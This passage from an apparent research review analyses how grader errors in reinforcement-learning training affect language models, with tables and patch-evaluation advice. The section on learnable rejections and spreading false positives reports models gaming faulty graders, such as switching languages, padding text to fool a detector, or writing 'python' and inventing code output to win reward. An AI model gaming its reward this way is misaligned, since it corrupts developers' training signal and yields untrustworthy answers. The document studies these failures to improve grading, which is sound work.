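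Youden's index, J, is 1 minus the share of correct work a grader rejects and the share of incorrect work it accepts. A perfect grader has a J of 1, and one that rejects 15% of correct work and accepts 5% of incorrect work has a J of 0.80. Because the trainer subtracts the group's mean, only differences between rewards affect the update, so random errors multiply the learning signal by J. At a J of zero the reward carries no information about correctness, and below zero incorrect work earns more reward on average than correct work.

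The trainer also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, σ. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) shows that the average advantage of correct rollouts then exceeds that of incorrect ones by J/σ. Since σ is largest when the grader accepts half of the rollouts, the two kinds of error have different effects at the same J. On a problem the model usually fails, false positives push the acceptance rate towards one half, which raises σ and shrinks the gap in advantage further. False negatives lower σ, which offsets part of the loss from a lower J. The effects are reversed on a problem the model usually solves.

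Rad and colleagues tested the theory by training Qwen2.5-3B on 10,239 Python problems, using groups of eight and randomly changing a test suite's verdicts. The table gives averages over five runs of 1,410 steps. The model solved about 12.8% of the validation problems before training.

| J | False-positive rate | False-negative rate | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
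| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

Rejecting 70% of correct work at random cut the gain from training by 60%. False positives did more harm than false negatives at the same J, as the formula predicts, but the difference was only about eight of the 594 validation problems. If 15% of a problem's rollouts are correct and σ is calculated within each group of eight, as in training, then by the formula the grader with only false negatives keeps about 34% of the clean signal and the one with only false positives keeps about 27%.

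Rad and colleagues instead connect the difference to their result for late training, when nearly all rollouts are correct. But according to that result, training converges faster without false negatives, which is the opposite of what they observed. The result also probably doesn't apply to a model that solves one problem in six.

Their theory also predicts that, for any J above zero, training eventually reaches the same accuracy as with a perfect grader, and that a J of 0.5 roughly doubles the number of steps needed. The runs were too short to test this. Gupta and Joshi add that the prediction of equal accuracy fails if the trainer penalises drift from a reference model, because accuracy then settles at a level that depends on J. Even if accuracy would eventually be the same, a developer with a fixed budget ends up with a worse model when training is slower.

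### When the grader rejects the whole group

J describes an average, but a group of eight rollouts on a problem may contain only one or two correct ones. If each rollout has a 20% chance of being correct, all eight are wrong 17% of the time (0.8⁸). If the grader also rejects half of the correct rollouts at random, each rollout has only a 10% chance of being accepted, and the grader rejects the whole group 43% of the time (0.9⁸). If it rejects every valid answer to the problem, it always rejects the whole group.

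| Chance that a rollout is correct | All rejected, no false negatives | All rejected, half of correct work lost at random | All rejected, every valid answer to the problem lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 17% | 43% | 100% |
| 40% | 2% | 17% | 100% |
| 60% | 0.1% | 6% | 100% |

Random false negatives matter less as the model improves, because a group is then more likely to contain several correct rollouts. Larger groups help for the same reason, and with sixteen rollouts the 43% falls to 19%. If the grader rejects every valid answer to a problem, neither a better model nor a larger group helps, and the model can improve on that problem only through what it learns from other problems.

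The false-negative rate alone doesn't distinguish these cases. A grader that rejects half of the correct rollouts on every problem has a rate of 50%, and so does one that rejects all correct rollouts on half of the problems. If each rollout has a 20% chance of being correct, the first grader rewards at least one rollout in 57% of groups, spread over all the problems. The second does so in 42% of groups, and half of the problems never receive a reward. Real graders fall between the two, since their errors tend to cluster by problem but aren't identical across a problem's rollouts.

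Clustered errors aren't always more harmful, though. Gupta and Joshi report an experiment by Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye that reversed some verdicts at random, creating both false positives and false negatives. Reversing every verdict in up to 15% of groups kept the best validation reward within 2 points of the clean run, while reversing 10% of individual verdicts lowered it by 3.0 to 4.7 points. One likely reason is that a unanimous group stays unanimous when all its verdicts are reversed, so it still produces no update. Reversing only one of its verdicts makes the group mixed, and it then produces an update based on the error.

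### What repairing real false negatives gained

Xu and colleagues trained two models on 5,000 mathematics problems, once with a rule-based grader alone and once with TinyV re-checking the grader's rejections. Re-checking raised the average score over four benchmarks from 51.82% to 54.46% for Qwen2.5-7B, and from 57.17% to 59.97% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

Most of the first model's gain came from one benchmark, which Xu and colleagues had built from problems whose answers are hard to verify. Its score there rose from 58.64% to 68.68%. Its scores on the other three changed by +1.00, −1.21 and +0.75 points, an average gain of less than 0.2. The second model gained more widely, with an average gain of 1.6 points on those three, but its 4.8-point gain on one of them amounts to only four questions.

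Xu and colleagues also chose training problems on which the grader had already rejected correct answers, so a more typical set would probably show a smaller gain. The scoring could have biased the comparison in either direction. A rule-based grader scored the three standard benchmarks, which may have favoured the model trained on that grader's rewards, since it had learned to write answers the grader accepts. Language models scored the hard-to-verify benchmark, which may have favoured the model trained with TinyV.

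Discarding every problem that is difficult to grade may reduce performance more than tolerating some false negatives. Xu and colleagues trained on 5,000 problems with easily checked answers from another collection, DeepScaleR, and the averages were 49.18% and 56.64%. Both are below the results from training on the harder problems with the uncorrected grader, though the two collections differ in other ways too.

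Cai and colleagues used their running estimate of the false-negative rate to correct the update itself. If the rate is 20%, the correction gives each accepted rollout a weight of +0.2 and each rejected one −0.8. The grader accepts 80% of correct rollouts, so their average weight is

0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × (−0.8) = 0

An incorrect rollout has an average weight of −J, which is −0.8 if there are no false positives. Training therefore makes incorrect rollouts less likely and, on average, neither reinforces nor penalises correct ones, so the probability of a correct answer rises. The correction has to replace the usual group normalisation, because subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation would cancel it.

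The table shows average scores on six mathematics benchmarks. "Re-checking only" means TinyV's re-checks changed some rewards, but the trainer didn't apply the correction.

| Model | Rule-based grader | Model judge | Re-checking only | Re-checking with correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 31.6% | 27.0% | 30.1% | 33.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 50.8% | 49.6% | 51.2% | 53.2% |
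| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 15.9% | 8.7% | 14.1% | 17.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 41.1% | 29.6% | 39.3% | 43.1% |

The correction gained 1.4 to 2.4 points over the rule-based grader, though Gupta and Joshi give 1.2 to 2.8 points, possibly from another version of the results. Re-checking alone did worse than the rule-based grader on three of the four models, unlike in the TinyV experiments. This may be because Cai and colleagues trained on DeepScaleR, whose answers Xu and colleagues describe as easy to verify, so there should have been few false negatives to recover. That also strengthens the suspicion that TinyV overturned too many rejections in these runs and inflated the estimated false negative rate. If so, part of the correction's gain may come from dropping the group normalisation instead of from a good estimate.

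Cai and colleagues also tested errors that depended on the answer's format. Their artificial grader rejected 5% of correct answers in some formats and 45% in others, and accepted 20% of incorrect answers. J was positive for both kinds of format, at 0.75 and 0.35, so the theory of random errors predicts that training would improve the model. But without the correction, the average score fell from 20.3% before training to 17.6%, while with the correction it rose to 31.9%. Gupta and Joshi report that the correction failed, even with the true error rates, in work by Zhu and Kang where the reference answers were mistakes the model tended to make.

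### Rejections that a model can learn to avoid

A model can't learn to avoid random rejections, but it can sometimes avoid systematic ones by changing how it writes its answers. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds of rejection on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, which a program can grade perfectly. They added one kind of error at a time, trained two models for 500 steps with groups of four, and tested them on 500 new sums.

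| Error added to the grader | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Rejects 20% of correct answers at random | 85.3% | 89.2% |
| Rejects 50% of correct answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Accepts 50% of incorrect answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects answers containing a common LaTeX marker | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Rejects answers without that marker | 85.1% | 84.6% |
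| Accepts answers within 10% of the true value | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

OLMo lost 13.5 points when the grader rejected half of its correct answers at random, but only 0.5 points when the grader rejected answers with the LaTeX marker. It learned to leave the marker out, and the grader's rewards were then accurate. When the grader instead rejected answers without the marker, OLMo lost 8.9 points, so even when a model can avoid rejections, the delay before it learns to do so can still hurt its performance.

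The researchers then made the grader reject every answer in English. The false-negative rate began near 100%, so J was close to zero and training should have barely progressed. Both models got around the rule and improved at arithmetic, though after a longer delay. Qwen switched to Chinese, as mentioned earlier, while OLMo added repetitive English words that confused the language detector. Developers wouldn't want either habit, and a benchmark that scores only the final number wouldn't detect them.

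A model can learn to avoid false rejections only if the grader accepts some alternative. Egashira and colleagues point out that if the grader rejects every answer in some domain (the all-rejected case again), the model gets no useful signal there and can at best stop improving. After a patch, a developer should therefore check whether a model could reasonably write the rejected solutions in a form that still passes.

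The results with random errors in this experiment also complicate the claim that false positives are worse than false negatives at equal J. Qwen did 1.9 points worse with false positives, which agrees with the claim, but OLMo did 7.4 points worse with false negatives. With clean rewards, both models improved from about 20% correct to around 90%, so much of their training took place when most rollouts were correct. At 85% correct, random false negatives at a rate of 50% would give mixed rewards to 86% of groups of four, compared with 27% for false positives at the same rate. Many of the reward differences within those groups would reflect only the grader's errors. That may explain OLMo's result, but not why Qwen's differed.

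### False positives that spread during training

The last three rows of the table show much larger losses than any from false negatives. When the grader accepted approximate answers, the false-positive rate approached 100% by about step 50. Almost every rollout then earned the reward, so the reward provided little signal for improving accuracy.

The two trigger words had different effects because they came with different behaviour. Models that learned to write "Certainly" mostly put it in front of sound reasoning, so their accuracy stalled but didn't collapse. Models that learned to write "python" produced code and then invented its output. Egashira and colleagues attribute the outcome to how often the trigger appears before training and whether rollouts containing it tend to be better or worse than average. An instruction-tuned model that never wrote "python" trained normally with the same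 faulty grader.

A grader's initial error rate is not enough to predict how much its errors will harm training. Accepting approximate answers on only one side of the true value let through fewer wrong answers at first than accepting them on both sides, but it produced worse models. A patch may not have to block an exploit every time. When "python" earned the false reward only half of the time, the models stopped exploiting it and trained almost as well as with a perfect grader. When it earned the reward 80% of the time, training didn't collapse completely but was much slower.

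Training doesn't always amplify false positives. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment by Zhang on the MBPP programming problems. It compared training on the original tests, which accepted some wrong code, with training on stricter ones. The original tests raised the training reward by 8.37 points, but accuracy on held-out problems differed by only 0.20. The amount of wrong code they accepted didn't grow over 800 training steps.

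### Weighing a patch

Suppose a patch reduces the false-positive rate from 10% to 1% and raises the false-negative rate from 5% to 20%. J, which is one minus the sum of the two rates, falls from 0.85 to 0.79. If all the errors are random, the patch looks like a small loss. It weakens the learning signal by about 7% before division by the standard deviation. With that division and groups of eight, the signal is about 14% weaker on problems the model solves 80% of the time and almost unchanged on those it solves 20% of the time.

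If the model can learn to trigger the false positives, however, the old grader's false-positive rate will rise from 10% during training. As it approaches 100%, the old grader's J falls towards −0.05, while the patched grader's stays at 0.79 if the model can't exploit the remaining errors. The patch is then clearly worth having. The choice between the graders therefore depends on each one's error rates after the model has adapted to it.

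The new false negatives need the same scrutiny. If they are random, they mostly slow training. But if the patch rejects every valid answer to some problems, the same rise in the false negative rate, from 5% to 20%, could remove all reward from about 16% of the problems. In that case, the developer should try to narrow the patch, even if it blocks a serious exploit.

A stricter patch raises J when the rollouts it newly rejects are correct less often than the batch as a whole, so auditing those rollouts can show directly whether J rose. In the running example, 25% of the 240 newly rejected rollouts were correct, compared with 32% of all 10,000. Estimated J therefore rose, but only from 0.838 to 0.846, and the audit's sampling error is large enough that the true change could be slightly negative.

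A developer who cares most about precision, the share of accepted rollouts that are correct, would use a much looser test. A patch raises precision whenever the rollouts it newly rejects are correct less often than the accepted ones, which in this example means less than 93% of the time. The two tests give different results when between 32% and 93% of the newly rejected rollouts are correct.

Gupta and Joshi credit Plesner and colleagues with the advice to put precision first. The best evidence for it is that false positives do damage when models learn to trigger them, while rejections that models can avoid have only a mild effect. The model judge's poor results in Cai and colleagues' experiments don't show whether it is better to put precision first or to maximise J, because both would have favoured the rule-based grader. Gupta and Joshi report that on MATH-500 the rule-based grader had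 a J of about 0.90 and a model judge about 0.50.

According to the same survey, Rad and colleagues advise maximising J instead, although they also warn that false positives are especially dangerous. Their experiments support J as a guide when errors are random. Judging by precision alone can also favour a useless grader. A grader that accepts no wrong answers but rejects 95% of correct ones has perfect precision and a J of only 0.05. On a problem with a 20% chance of success, it would reject all eight rollouts 92% of the time.

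A reasonable rule is to put precision first when the model could learn to produce the false positives at will, and to compare J when it probably couldn't. The model could learn to produce false positives that share a phrase, a hard-coded output or a way of tampering with the tests. In either case, the developer should check whether the false negatives cluster on particular problems.

Another option is to use a slow but accurate grader occasionally. In Egashira and colleagues' experiments, using a perfect grader at one step in ten mostly prevented the stalls. Preventing the collapse caused by "python" required using it at half of the steps, which could be too expensive if people have to do the grading.

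The evidence for any such rule comes from a narrow range of models and tasks. Gupta and Joshi found that 44 of the 46 studies that trained a model used one from the Qwen family, few used models above 32 billion parameters, and most covered mathematics. They found no training studies of grading errors on long agent tasks. Models outside the Qwen family can respond very differently. When Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards on 40% of questions, Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.02% on MATH-500, close to its 75.85% with clean rewards. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when they reversed the rewards on 30%, although J was still 0.4.

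Qwen models can improve even when the reward is unrelated to correctness. Gupta and Joshi report that random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for true rewards. Researchers disagree about the reason, and one explanation is that the model had already seen the benchmark. A gain of two or three points on this model and benchmark after repairing a grader is therefore weak evidence that the repair helped.

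A developer who doubts a patch to a grader can test it by continuing training from the same checkpoint with the patched and unpatched versions, then scoring both models with an independent grader. The runs have to be long enough for an exploit to appear. In an experiment by Wang and colleagues that Gupta and Joshi describe, models took between 68 and 478 steps to exploit six of the eight biases planted in a model judge, and never exploited the other two.
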